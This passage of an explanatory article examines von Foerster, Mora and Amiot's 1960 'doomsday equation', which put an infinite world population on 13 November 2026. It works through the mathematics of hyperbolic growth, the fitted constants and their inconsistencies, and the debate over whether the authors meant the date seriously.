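# Von Foerster's 1960 doomsday equation and forecasts of a population singularity

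## What is hyperbolic growth, and why does it point to a date?

The doomsday equation is a formula for world population whose value becomes infinite on a particular date. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted it to about two thousand years of population estimates in *Doomsday*, an article in *Science*, and arrived at Friday 13 November 2026, which has now passed. DeGeurin reported in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that world population was around 8.3 billion a month before that date. The population is growing more slowly than it did in 1960. According to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, the growth rate was highest in 1963, at over 2% a year, and had fallen below 1% by 2020.

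The equation has little in common, apart from its name, with the probabilistic "doomsday argument" of the astrophysicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie. They use a person's place in the order of all human births to infer a likely limit on how many humans will ever live.

### Three laws of growth

Mathematicians write the number of people added in a year as dN/dt, where N is population and t is time. The growth rate is that number as a percentage of the existing population. Adding 80 million people in a year is 2% growth in a population of 4 billion, but 1% in a population of 8 billion. The three laws below differ in what happens to the growth rate as N increases.

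| | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | r, constant | r(1 − N/M), falls as N rises | N/C, rises with N |
| Equation | dN/dt = rN | dN/dt = rN(1 − N/M) | dN/dt = N²/C |
| Solution | N = N1 e^(r(t − t1)) | N = M/(1 + e^(−r(t − th))) | N = C/(t0 − t) |
| Doubling time | Fixed, at 0.693/r | Lengthens; no further doubling once N passes M/2 | Half the time remaining before t0 |
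| Long run | Exceeds any limit eventually, but is finite at every date | Levels off at M | Infinite at t0 |

Here r, M and C are constants, N1 is the population at the starting date t1, and th is the date when a logistic population reaches half its ceiling.

A population grows exponentially, following the law of the English economist Thomas Malthus, if its birth and death rates stay the same whatever its size. Von Foerster and colleagues compared this condition to paradise, with no hazards, unlimited food and no harmful competition. At 2% a year, such a population doubles about every 35 years, whether it numbers 3 million or 3 billion.

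The nineteenth-century Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst argued that resources must run short, so he subtracted a term proportional to the square of the population from the equation for exponential growth. This gives the logistic curve, in which growth is close to exponential while the population N is small compared with the carrying capacity M. The per-capita growth rate halves by the time N reaches M/2 and approaches zero near M. The curve has succeeded in cases that von Foerster and colleagues mention, such as fruit flies in milk bottles and bacterial colonies in petri dishes.

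Hyperbolic growth reverses the sign of Verhulst's correction, so that crowding speeds up growth. In its simplest form, the growth rate is proportional to population: twice as many people grow at twice the percentage rate, and therefore add four times as many people a year. According to Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, hyperbolic growth differs from exponential growth in that each person adds the same fixed amount to the growth rate of the whole population, however many others there are. The date follows from the equation alone, whatever the historical and technological reasons people might have such an effect on one another.

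### From the equation to the date

The derivation takes a few lines. Start from

dN/dt = N²/C

and divide both sides by N². The left-hand side is then (1/N²)(dN/dt), which is the rate of change of 1/N with its sign reversed. So

d(1/N)/dt = −1/C.

The right-hand side is a constant. Whatever the population does, its reciprocal 1/N falls by the same amount every year, and a quantity that falls by a fixed amount every year reaches zero after a definite time. If the population is N1 at date t1, then 1/N starts at 1/N1 and reaches zero after C/N1 years. That moment is the singularity date:

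t0 = t1 + C/N1.

At any earlier time 1/N = (t0 − t)/C, and turning both sides upside down gives the simple hyperbola,

N = C/(t0 − t) = C/s,

where s is the time remaining. As s shrinks to zero, N grows without limit.

With round numbers close to those of 1960, a population N1 of 3 billion and a constant C of 198 billion (in people multiplied by years), C/N1 is 66 years, so the singularity falls in 2026. With 2 billion people and the same C, the wait would be 99 years. The law of growth therefore gives a date only when combined with the population at a given moment. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, use the mathematical term for this, a "movable" singularity.

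The growth rate on a simple hyperbola is N/C, or 1/s, where s is the number of years left until the singularity. A population following the curve and growing at 2% a year is thus 50 years from its singularity date. Small errors in the measured rate shift this estimate by years. A rate of 1.8% would put the date about 56 years away, and a rate of 2.2% about 45. A usable estimate therefore requires fitting the curve to a long run of data.

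### Shrinking doubling times

Since N = C/s, the population doubles whenever the time remaining halves, so the doubling time is always half the time remaining. The example population grows as follows.

| Years remaining | Population (billions) | Growth rate (% a year) | Next doubling takes (years) | 1/N (per billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 33 | 0.333 |
| 55 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 27.5 | 0.278 |
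| 44 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 22 | 0.222 |
| 33 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 16.5 | 0.167 |
| 22 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 11 | 0.111 |
| 11 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 5.5 | 0.056 |
| 0 | No finite value | No finite value | – | 0 |

Starting 66 years before the date, successive doublings take 33 years, 16.5, 8.25, 4.125 and so on. Each takes half of the remaining time, and the endless series adds up to exactly 66 years. After ten doublings there are about 3 trillion people and 23 days left; after twenty, 33 minutes remain. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite span, which is why the formula has a last day and an exponential does not. A population growing exponentially from the same 3 billion people and 1.5% growth rate would be at 3.5 billion after 11 years, close to the hyperbola's 3.6 billion. After 66 years it would reach about 8.2 billion. That is close to the true figure for 2026, but only by coincidence, since the real growth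 rate was first higher than 1.5% and then lower.

Doubling times must shrink fast enough to produce a date. Suppose the first doubling took 33 years, the next three took a half, a third and a quarter of that time, and so on. These intervals shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the population stays finite at every date. This happens, roughly, when the growth rate rises with the logarithm of population. Johansen and Sornette state that a singularity does follow at a finite time if the growth rate rises in proportion to any positive power of population, however small.

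Such cases give the general hyperbola N = C/s^k, which von Foerster and colleagues used. The exponent k measures how steeply the curve climbs. The growth rate is k/s, and the doubling time is a fraction, 1 − 2^(−1/k), of the time remaining. That fraction is one half for k = 1, about 29% for k = 2 and 75% for k = 1/2. Because it stays fixed along any one curve, the doubling times always add up to the time remaining.

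Nielsen objects to describing a hyperbola by its doubling time, because the figure is out of date as soon as it is calculated. On the curve Nielsen uses as an illustration, the doubling time is 540 years in the year 1000, 490 years in 1100 and 40 years in 2000. If the doubling time had stayed at 540 years, the population would have multiplied by 3.6 over the thousand years after 1000, rather than by nearly 14 as it does on the hyperbola. This is a fair warning against projecting from one doubling time, but a sequence of them is still a useful check on whether growth is hyperbolic. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, dates a population of one billion to 1805, two billion to 1926, four billion to 1974 and eight billion to 2022. Those doublings took 121, 48 and 48 years, but on a simple hyperbola the last would have taken about half as long as the one before.

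### A straight line that reaches zero

A graph of hyperbolic growth runs almost flat for centuries and then seems to turn upwards, as if something had happened at the bend. The last column of the table above shows no such break, because 1/N falls by the same 0.056 every 11 years. A graph of 1/N against time is therefore a straight line sloping down, and the singularity date, t0, can be found by extending that line to the time axis with a ruler. For exponential growth, the graph of 1/N is a curve that flattens out and never touches the axis.

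Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, recommends the reciprocal plot, which physicists commonly use for quantities that diverge at a phase transition, and reports knowing of no demographic paper that contains one. At least one earlier paper, *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015), does. Von Foerster and colleagues drew a different graph, with logarithmic scales for both population and time remaining. On those axes a hyperbola with any exponent is a straight line whose slope gives k, but one must choose t0 before plotting any points. The reciprocal plot doesn't require choosing t0 first, but it gives a straight line only if k = 1.

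The reciprocal plot also makes departures from hyperbolic growth easy to see, an advantage that *Unified Growth Theory Contradicted by the Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Growth* (2016) points out. If growth falls behind the hyperbola, the points rise above the line before it reaches the axis. The drawback is at the early end of the graph, where the smallest and least certain populations take up most of the height. Johansen and Sornette put world population two thousand years ago at roughly 300 million, which plots at 3.3 per billion. If the true number was 250 million, the point moves up to 4.0, a shift twice the height of the point for 3 billion.

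Nielsen argues that because the line is straight, there was never a moment when slow growth gave way to fast, and that theories dividing history into stagnation and take-off try to explain a change that never happened. The argument is correct for a single hyperbola but weaker for the human record, which may not follow one. Yakovenko finds that the line becomes about four times steeper around 1700, and the 2015 paper also found two distinct lines in its twelve thousand years of estimates.

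### What the singularity means

No population can be infinite, so a formula that gives an infinite population at t0 must stop describing people at some earlier time. In the example, with 18 months remaining, the population has to double in nine months, the length of a pregnancy. About 13 hours before t0, there is one person for every square metre of land on Earth, based on von Foerster and colleagues' figure for land area. After t0, t0 − t is negative, so the formula gives a negative population.

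Singularities of this kind are common in applied mathematics, and the quantity itself need not become infinite. Johansen and Sornette give an equation whose solution has a finite value at the critical time while its growth rate becomes infinite. They call singularities "mathematical idealisations" that do not occur in reality. They also make the stronger claim that a singularity foreshadows an abrupt change of regime, much as a diverging measurement signals a phase transition in a material. The first claim follows from the mathematics, but the second depends on what replaces the law when it breaks down, which the equation does not describe. A population could leave the hyperbola for a plateau, a decline or a merely exponential rise, either decades before t0 or shortly before it.

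*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives hyperbolic growth from a model in which each member of a population becomes more productive as the population size, N, rises. It simplifies the equation by assuming that this effect is small, which leaves one term proportional to N and one proportional to N². While N is small, the first term dominates and growth is nearly exponential. When N is large, the second dominates and the solution approaches von Foerster's hyperbola. But the simplifying assumption excludes a large N, so the hyperbola appears only where the approximation has already failed, and the date t0 at which it becomes infinite is a property of the simplified equation. For a population that really has followed a hyperbola, t0 has a firmer meaning: it is the latest date by which that growth must have stopped.

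## How did the 1960 paper arrive at 13 November 2026?

The doomsday equation began as a general theory of populations, which its authors then tested on humans. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, had contributed to a book on how cells multiply in 1959. The historian MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, describes Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot as two of von Foerster's students. All three belonged to the university's department of electrical engineering. They started from birth and death rates, argued that communication makes human growth speed up as numbers rise, and then used historical estimates to find a date.

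### Births, deaths and competition

Von Foerster and colleagues begin with two facts about any closed population: each member comes into being through another member, and each is gone after a finite time. Suppose that every member has γ offspring a year and lives for L years on average. In a year, a fraction 1/L of the population dies, so

dN/dt = γN − N/L = aN.

The number a is the growth rate, which the paper calls "productivity". With an average life of 50 years, 2% of the population dies each year. If births add 3.5% a year, the population grows by 1.5%. As long as both rates stay the same, the population grows exponentially, as it does in the paper's paradise.

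In reality, fertility differs between members of a population and changes with age. To handle this, von Foerster and colleagues average birth and death rates over all ages and several generations, which removes short-term fluctuations. Hunger, predators and competition are harder to deal with because they change the averages themselves. A long-term forecast therefore needs an assumption about how the growth rate depends on the environment. Verhulst's logistic curve assumes that crowding slows growth, and von Foerster and colleagues see merit in this for many species. They concede that mates are easier to find in a larger population, but judge that fiercer competition outweighs this advantage.

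### Coalitions against nature

Von Foerster and his co-authors make an exception for species whose members communicate well. Their argument comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. Members that communicate poorly have to compete in what the authors call an almost zero-sum game with many players, where one player's gain is nearly always another's loss. Communication lets the players form coalitions. If the links between them become strong enough, the whole population acts as one player in a two-person game, with nature as its opponent.

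Each additional person may then strengthen the coalition, making hazards less deadly and living conditions better. The authors cite as evidence the steady build-up of human societies, the growth of cities in recent centuries and the spread of mass communication. MacEachern connects the idea with cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, in which von Foerster was a leading figure. In MacEachern's account, von Foerster believed that humans could organise themselves to avoid the famine, disease and war that Malthus had expected to limit population.

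The authors put the claim cautiously, calling it "not absurd". To turn it into an equation, they add that the growth rate partly reflects the standard of living, so that a population that lives better should grow faster. They then propose that

a = a0 N^(1/k),

where a0 and k are numbers to find from data. The larger k is, the weaker the effect of numbers on growth. If k is 10, a doubling of the population raises its growth rate by about 7%. If k is 2, the growth rate rises by 41%, and if k is 1, it doubles. The authors expected a "weak" effect.

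The coalition argument gives no reason to choose a power of N over some other rising function. Smith and Moore (2004) cover the same equation in *World Population Growth*, an online lesson for the Mathematical Association of America, and warn students that no particular scientific reason favours a power, which is merely the simplest way to make growth faster than exponential. The choice affects the date, because a growth rate that rose only with the logarithm of population would never produce a singularity.

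### Solving the equation

Putting the new growth rate into dN/dt = aN gives

dN/dt = a0 N^(1 + 1/k).

The method that solved the simple hyperbola works here too, with N^(−1/k) in place of 1/N. Its rate of change is

d(N^(−1/k))/dt = −(1/k) N^(−1 − 1/k) (dN/dt) = −a0/k.

The powers of N cancel, so N^(−1/k) falls by the same amount, a0/k, every year. If the population is N1 at date t1, this quantity reaches zero at

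t0 = t1 + (k/a0) N1^(−1/k).

At any earlier date N^(−1/k) = (a0/k)s, where s is the time remaining. Raising both sides to the power −k gives the general hyperbola,

N = C/s^k, with C = (k/a0)^k.

The authors call t0 "doomsday" because on that date N becomes infinite and "the clever population annihilates itself". Three numbers, t0, C and k, determine the curve. The theory doesn't give their values, so the authors had to derive the date from the historical record.

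### Twenty-four estimates of world population

Von Foerster and colleagues chose humans because they expected human history to offer the most reliable long-run data on a species that communicates. They used world totals, which migration doesn't affect and in which local fluctuations partly cancel out. They found 24 estimates in the literature, from the time of Christ to 1958, a span they count as about 100 generations.

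They then removed any estimate they suspected was a copy, because two almanacs that take a figure from the same encyclopedia provide only one piece of evidence. They do not report how many estimates they removed. In a note, they say they also left the year 1958 out of the calculation, but they give no reason.

Most of the works the paper cites for its estimates and graph are general reference books, including the *Encyclopedia Americana*, the *World Almanac* and a Harper's book of facts from 1906. It also cites League of Nations and United Nations publications. The older numbers in such books are reconstructions rather than counts. The MAA lesson describes the earliest entries in its own population table as educated guesses at best, and notes that there is no world census even for recent years. Removing duplicate estimates does not make the rest fully independent, since historians may have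 worked from the same few records. The paper plots its estimates but does not list them, which makes the calculation hard to repeat exactly.

### The fitted curve

Von Foerster and his colleagues found the three constants by least squares, which selects the values that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the data. They obtained the following results.

| Constant | Fitted value | What it determines |
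|---|---|---|
| t0 | 2026.87 ± 5.50 | The date at which the curve becomes infinite |
| C | (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11 | The size of the population at a given time remaining |
| k | 0.990 ± 0.009 | How steeply the curve climbs |

The finished formula is therefore

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / s^0.99.

The root mean square deviation, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large misses, was about 7%.

At the start of 1960, the time remaining was 2026.87 − 1960 = 66.87 years. Raised to the power 0.99, this is 64.1. Dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.8 billion people. The MAA table, which draws on later work including US Census Bureau data, lists 3.0 billion. The same calculation for other years gives the comparison below.

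| Year | 1960 formula (millions) | Later estimate (millions) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 187 | 200 | −7% |
| 1650 | 504 | 545 | −8% |
| 1800 | 833 | 906 | −8% |
| 1900 | 1,481 | 1,608 | −8% |
| 1950 | 2,432 | 2,517 | −3% |
| 1960 | 2,792 | 3,005 | −7% |

The formula's population figures are too low in every row, but by a similar proportion each time, so the error barely affects the date. If every estimate were 8% higher, C would be 8% higher and the curve would still become infinite at the same moment. t0 depends on how fast the population multiplied from one century to the next, and the formula agrees well with the later estimates on this. It gives growth of 89% between 1900 and 1960, compared with 87% in the later estimates.

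A larger exponent can partly make up for a later date. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online tutorial that lets readers adjust the constants, gives a singularity around 2100 with k = 1.17 as another reasonably good fit. But those settings fit the decades just before 1960 poorly, since they imply growth of only 52% between 1900 and 1960. The recent figures are the strongest evidence against such a late date, because curves with quite different dates lie close together in the earlier centuries, when the singularity was still far away.

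The fitted value of k also conflicts with the theory behind it. The coalition model assumed that the power of N would be small, an assumption Smith and Moore ask their students to check against the fit. The fitted power, 1/k, is 1.01, so the growth rate rises slightly more than in proportion to population. Von Foerster and colleagues do not discuss the mismatch, but they say the formula adequately summarizes the data even for a reader who rejects the reasoning that led to it. That position is fair, but the close fit is then no evidence for coalitions in particular, because anything that made the growth rate proportional to population would have produced the same curve.

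### Two constants that do not match the formulas

Two numbers in the article are inconsistent with its own equations. One is the doubling time, which the article gives as 0.445 times the time remaining, s. Its general formula for the doubling time, s × (1 − 2^(−1/k)), gives 0.503s when k is 0.99. A coefficient of 0.445 would require a k of about 1.18, far outside the reported error.

The smaller coefficient, 0.445, is still in use. Shendruk (2026) reports in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that by von Foerster's mathematics the population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960 and would double every five years by 2016. Those figures match 0.445, whereas 0.503 gives doubling times of about 34 years and five and a half years.

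The other number is a0, the constant in the growth-rate equation. The authors give it as 5.5 × 10^−12, and *End of the world in 2026?* repeats the value. Rearranging C = (k/a0)^k gives a0 = k/C^(1/k), which is about 4.3 × 10^−12 with the fitted constants. Dividing k by C without the power 1/k gives the printed value. C is so large that leaving out the power changes the answer by almost a third, even though the power is very close to 1. With the printed a0, a population of 2.8 billion would grow at 1.9% a year instead of the fitted curve's 1.5% in 1960.

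Neither slip affects the date. The authors fitted t0, C and k directly, and they calculated the other two numbers afterwards.

### Extending the curve forwards

To project a future date from past data, von Foerster and his co-authors had to assume that population growth would continue in the same way. They defended this assumption with a principle they called "adequate technology". Several technological revolutions had taken place in two thousand years, yet the population estimates stayed close to a single smooth curve. They concluded that people had always developed the technology to feed themselves, or else had always produced enough people for their technological tasks. Since the principle had held for over 100 generations, they expected it to hold for at least three more. They counted about 20 years to a generation, so three generations would cover most of the time from 1960 to 2026.

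The data give this principle only limited support. A population cannot outgrow its food supply for long, so past populations would look "adequately" fed whether technology kept up with population or hunger limited population to what technology could support. Two dozen estimates in two thousand years are also too few to show every setback, since a plague or famine can begin and end between two estimates.

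As further support, von Foerster and his coauthors claim that earlier rulers could have predicted the date using the formula and the evidence of their own times: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put the margin for a forecast made in 1960 at about ten years. They say that simple calculations show this, but do not include them.

Much of the improvement across the sequence comes from the shorter time remaining until 2026. Taking the years 800, 1600 and 1810 for the three rulers, the time remaining was about 1,227, 427 and 217 years. The claimed errors are 24%, 26% and 14% of those spans, and ten years is 15% of the time remaining in 1960. Relative to the time remaining, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" therefore claimed no more precision for its own forecast than for Napoleon's.

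A rough calculation shows where the 300-year margin claimed for Charlemagne's forecast might come from. Suppose he had population estimates for the years 1 and 800, each with a 7% error, and knew that growth followed a simple hyperbola. With the singularity on the fitted date in 2026, the population should have multiplied by about 1.65 between those years. The two errors combine to about 10% in this ratio, so his figure could lie between 1.49 and 1.82. The singularity would then fall between about 1780 and 2440, which roughly matches the claimed margin.

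Charlemagne could not have made this calculation. Nobody in the year 800 had an estimate of world population, let alone one accurate to 7%, and the figures scholars now use for that period are much later reconstructions. He would also have needed the exponent k, which such rough data could not have given him. A curve with k = 2 can pass through the same two populations and differ from the simple hyperbola by less than 2% in the year 400, yet it becomes infinite around the year 3600. Von Foerster and his co-authors knew that k was close to 1 only because they had later data, so their claim about Charlemagne relies on knowledge from after his time.

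### Extending the curve backwards

The authors also applied the formula to the past, which they present as fun. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago. For 12 million years ago, it gives no more than perhaps 15,000 of "Hurzeler's Abominable Coal Men", a reference to *Oreopithecus*, a fossil ape from Tuscany that was in the news at the time.

The equation puts a population of one, a hypothetical Adam, about 200 billion years in the past. Von Foerster and his co-authors note that this is far more than even the wildest astronomical guess at the age of the universe, for which they cite a then-current estimate of 24 billion years. The date is so remote because the growth rate in the equation rises with population, so a small population barely grows. On this curve, the population a million years ago would have been 200,000, growing by one person every five years.

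Von Foerster and his colleagues explain the absurd result by saying that the assumption of communication loses its meaning so far back in time. The explanation is reasonable, but it implies that the law holds only under certain conditions, and the formula does not show where those conditions end. They found the limit in the past because they could compare the result with the age of the universe, but they had no such check on the future.

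### Why the thirteenth of November

The estimate of 2026.87 ± 5.50 covers eleven years, from the middle of May 2021 to the middle of May 2032. The exact day in the title comes from the two decimals. In a year of 365 days, 0.87 of the year is 317.55 days, so 2026.87 falls early in the afternoon of Saturday 14 November. But because 2026.87 is rounded, the unrounded value could lie anywhere from 2026.865 to 2026.875, which is from the late afternoon of 12 November to the morning of 16 November. That range includes Friday the 13th.

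The date would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that this was the reason for choosing it: "It was a joke." He added that the science does not support such precision, and referred to the error of five and a half years that the authors give with their estimate.

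Without a list of the authors' 24 estimates, readers cannot tell how much luck the joke required. A year written to two decimals covers parts of four or five calendar days, so a fit would come that close to a given birthday about one time in eighty. The authors may have noticed the coincidence and used it. They could also have adjusted the result slightly, since a shift of a few months would have been small compared with the error of 5.5 years.

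In 1960, TIME reported in *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* that Friday 13 November was the "most likely date", but it is only slightly more likely than the dates around it. If the error of 5.5 years is the standard deviation of a bell curve, the chance that the singularity falls on that day is about 1 in 5,000, and the chance for the same day a year later is less than 2% lower. This calculation also assumes that the hyperbola is the right law and will continue to hold. The 5.5 years reflect only the scatter of the estimates around the curve, and do not allow for changes in how people live or how many children they have.

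## Did the authors mean the date as a forecast?

Readers have taken the date as a forecast of what would happen in 2026, as a warning of what would happen unless people had fewer children, and as satire on the population debate of the 1950s. These readings overlap, since a warning can be funny, and it persuades no one unless the danger is plausible. MacEachern, who has studied von Foerster's papers, adds the possibility that the date was a mathematical parlour trick. He thinks the article's "bare-faced absurdity" made it irresistible and its purpose hard to discern.

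### How the press reported it

Much of the press read the date as a forecast. Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) appeared two weeks after the article, and its headline stated no conditions. In October 1961 Keay, a physicist at the University of Canterbury, told readers of the New Zealand newspaper *The Press* about a scientific forecast of "standing room only" before very long. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists three cartoons about the article by Walt Kelly, who drew the comic strip *Pogo*. People still commonly read the date as a forecast. DeGeurin writes that the authors expected humanity to die out in the autumn of 2026, and calls the estimate "dead wrong".

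TIME was more careful in 1960, reporting that von Foerster "does not really believe" that the human race will reach infinity in 66 years, and that he used the equation to draw attention to the trouble ahead for any population whose growth keeps accelerating. This is early evidence that he did not mean the date as a forecast, but it may not be independent of the paper. Every remark of his that TIME quotes comes from the paper, so the reporter may have inferred his beliefs from it. TIME also got one argument backwards. It said von Foerster thought even the best food technology could not keep ahead of population growth, when he and his co-authors had argued that it would.

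### A forecast about food, a projection about people

The authors wrote in their subtitle that population will approach infinity on the given date "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". Demographers call this a projection, because it shows what follows from stated assumptions. Someone who makes a forecast also expects the assumptions to hold.

Elsewhere the authors sound more like forecasters. They write that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and they have "considerable confidence" that technology will keep people fed for at least three more generations. But they do not claim that births will stay high until 2026, and they devote the last part of the article to ways of reducing them. So they forecast that hunger would not stop population growth, but only projected where that growth would lead if it continued. DeGeurin considers them right about hunger,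 because human ingenuity has kept the world mostly fed.

The line about people being "squeezed to death" is part of an argument about whether food shortages will limit population growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues say they hope to add fuel to a "heated controversy" over population control, and they describe its two camps with some mockery. The optimists welcome growth because it brings them more buyers of baby goods, more voters or more souls, and they trust technology to keep pace. The pessimists expect exhausted resources, a poisoned environment and a loss of human dignity. The authors agree with the optimists that food will keep pace, but use this to argue against them. If hunger doesn't slow growth, the population will keep rising until there is no room left, and our great-great-grandchildren will die of crowding instead of starvation.

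This resembles a *reductio ad absurdum*, in which a writer accepts an opponent's premise in order to derive an impossible result, without believing the result. The authors were attacking the idea that growth can safely continue without limit, and deriving an infinite population on a particular Friday made the attack memorable. They used satire to make a serious point. They would hardly have needed two dozen population estimates and a least-squares fit with error bars if they had wanted only to make fun of demographers.

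### The peoplo-stat

The authors' remedy is a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would control population as a thermostat controls temperature. They care less about which level it maintains than about keeping the number constant, which requires births to equal deaths. In their first equation, this means that the birth rate γ must equal the death rate 1/L. People were living longer and nobody wished to reverse that, so the birth rate had to come down.

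In the earlier example of a 50-year average life and 1.5% growth, births must fall from 3.5% of the population a year to 2%, a cut of 43%. The authors estimated that births must fall by about half, to an average of just over two children per family, which is close to what demographers now call replacement fertility. They also warned that delay would make the task harder. On their fitted curve, the growth rate reaches about 2.7% by 1990, and the cut would then be 57% with the same length of life.

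The calculation ignores age. A population with many young people keeps growing for decades after families shrink to replacement size, because the large generations already born have yet to become parents. The global birth rate has since fallen by roughly as much as the authors wanted. MacEachern notes in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) that it is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Population is still growing, partly because death rates have fallen as well.

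The authors were much less definite about means. They listed suggestions already in circulation, including legislation, heavy taxes on families with more than two children and an end to tax deductions, but endorsed none of them. They also mentioned space travel as an alternative, regretting that the travellers could not be allowed to re-enter Earth. TIME reported that von Foerster himself considered heavy taxation comparatively painless, and noted at the end that he had three children. MacEachern finds the authors' article unclear about whether the peoplo-stat meant birth control or coercion. The difference mattered at the time because some writers on population wanted reproductive rights for everyone, while others proposed licensing childbirth or cutting off foreign aid.

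The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the equation, in which the growth rate depends only on the number of people, but not of the article, which proposes with its peoplo-stat that people make that choice.

### The exchange in *Science*

The article drew enough letters for *Science* to print them in two batches. The issue of 24 March 1961 contained letters from J. S. Robertson, V. P. Bond and E. P. Cronkite, and from W. E. Hutton, W. E. Howland and M. Shinbrot. Von Foerster and colleagues replied in the same issue. The exchange took up about ten pages, twice the length of the original article.

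Ansley Coale, a demographer at Princeton, followed in June. According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, Coale wrote that most demographers had taken the whole article as a joke, and that its theory could not withstand scrutiny. The authors answered that mortality and fertility might be enough to describe the growth of a fruit fly population, but not a human one. They added that if Coale was still confused, he should ask a physicist for help with the equations.

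The fruit-fly answer makes better sense as a claim about causes. Taken literally, it is wrong, because births and deaths determine the size of any closed population, human or insect, and the paper's own first equation depends on this. Demographers usually projected births and deaths from separate trends, age group by age group. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that both rates depended on how well the population as a whole could cooperate, so projecting them separately would miss their shared cause. This disagreement about method gave Coale reason to take the theory seriously enough to criticise it, whatever he thought of the date.

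The length of the reply is also evidence that the article was not only satire. Coale's letter spanned two pages and the reply spanned six. If the authors had only been joking, they would have lost nothing by telling Coale so, since by his account most of his profession already thought they were.

They returned to the subject in a letter titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", which Umpleby dates to 13 April 1962. That distinction applies to their own article. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" has the form of a forecast, but the subtitle adds an "if" that makes it a projection. A reader who saw only the headline in Science News could not have known about the condition. The authors are partly responsible for this, because they chose to put the date in the title and the condition in the subtitle.

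MacEachern observes that von Foerster never signalled in these defences that he was joking. Von Foerster also returned to human demography, contrary to MacEachern's claim that he never wrote about it again. His laboratory at Illinois issued his report *The Numbers of Man, Past and Future* in 1966. He therefore stayed with the subject for at least six years, longer than one would expect if the article had been just a joke.

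### Von Foerster's papers

The archive shows that the authors worked deliberately on the presentation. MacEachern reports that in an earlier version humanity would "choke" to death on 13 November 2026. He considers the published word, "squeezed", clearer and funnier. He also notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician in Austria, and he sees a magician's stagecraft in the article, including a reluctance to reveal the trick. The change of verb is good evidence that the authors wanted to amuse their readers. It doesn't help establish whether they believed in the curve, because people die of overcrowding in both versions.

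*Science* sent von Foerster a deadpan letter that it planned to publish in response to the paper. He took it for an attack and submitted a withering rebuttal. At the last moment he learned that the letter was a joke, and he hurriedly revised his answer before it went to print. His first reaction is informative because he had assumed that the writer was criticising serious work and had defended it as such.

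Von Foerster enjoyed the attention, and told the editor of *Science* that he sometimes felt he was the one "squeezed to death by the flood of responses". One of the few letters from the public that survive in his files came from a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who had read about the article in TIME. She wrote in November 1960 that overpopulation would soon stop being a problem if women could have only the children they wanted. Doctors offered them birth control that was "half safe", she said, and the law then left them no choice about an unwanted pregnancy. She described a woman who had spent one pregnancy in a wheelchair, had begged for sterilisation afterwards, and was now pregnant and in a wheelchair again. The letter writer herself had two teenage daughters and a part-time job, and was expecting another child in middle age. She asked von Foerster to help change the law.

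Von Foerster replied that he was deeply touched and agreed with everything she had said. He told her that he came from a family with a strong commitment to women's rights, and promised to use whatever influence he had. MacEachern does not think the correspondence settles the article's purpose, and some of the warmth may have been courtesy to a stranger in distress. Still, von Foerster was writing privately, with no reason to keep up a joke, and he treated limiting births as a cause he supported. The letter also suggests that he would rather let women decide than compel them, which is unclear from the article.

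### Rocha's objection to Birchenall

The question of intent came up again in *Science* as the date approached. In 2026 the economist Javier Birchenall published a retrospective there, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, welcomes it for recovering an innovative and often forgotten model, including its predictions' successes and ultimate failure, but objects that Birchenall misses the tongue-in-cheek nature of the original paper.

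Rocha had discussed the article with von Foerster, who supported his early career and wrote him letters of recommendation. As Rocha remembers it, von Foerster wanted people to curb population growth before the planet's finite resources limited it. Rocha recalls that he also wanted to show that a "stationary" model, one whose rule of growth never changes, is hopeless for systems that adapt and regulate themselves.

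The call to act closely matches the 1960 text, where the authors say that people need not wait for an external mechanism and can take control themselves. The attack on stationary models is harder to find. The authors extrapolate from a hundred generations to the next three and never warn that past data are a poor guide to a self-regulating system. Von Foerster may have intended readers to draw that lesson from the absurd result. The conversations took place decades after he wrote the article, so he may also have come to see it this way later, as his thinking about cybernetics developed.

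Rocha and Birchenall can both be right. The available evidence suggests that von Foerster did not believe in the date, and MacEachern told Gibbs he doubts that any of the authors "genuinely believed humanity would end this 13 November". Whether the formula predicted population well is a separate question, which can be answered by comparing it with later counts. The authors invited that comparison, even if they were being ironic, when they claimed to know the date to within about ten years.

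Von Foerster and his co-authors made a conditional projection and called for deliberate limits on births. They also believed that growth would keep accelerating unless societies set out to control it. They made fun of optimists for hoping that "at some time, somehow" something would stop the race to self-destruction, and they thought a "peoplo-stat" to control population would be extraordinarily difficult to establish. Their belief about growth could turn out to be wrong even if nobody had ever expected an infinite population.

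## Why would more people make population grow faster?

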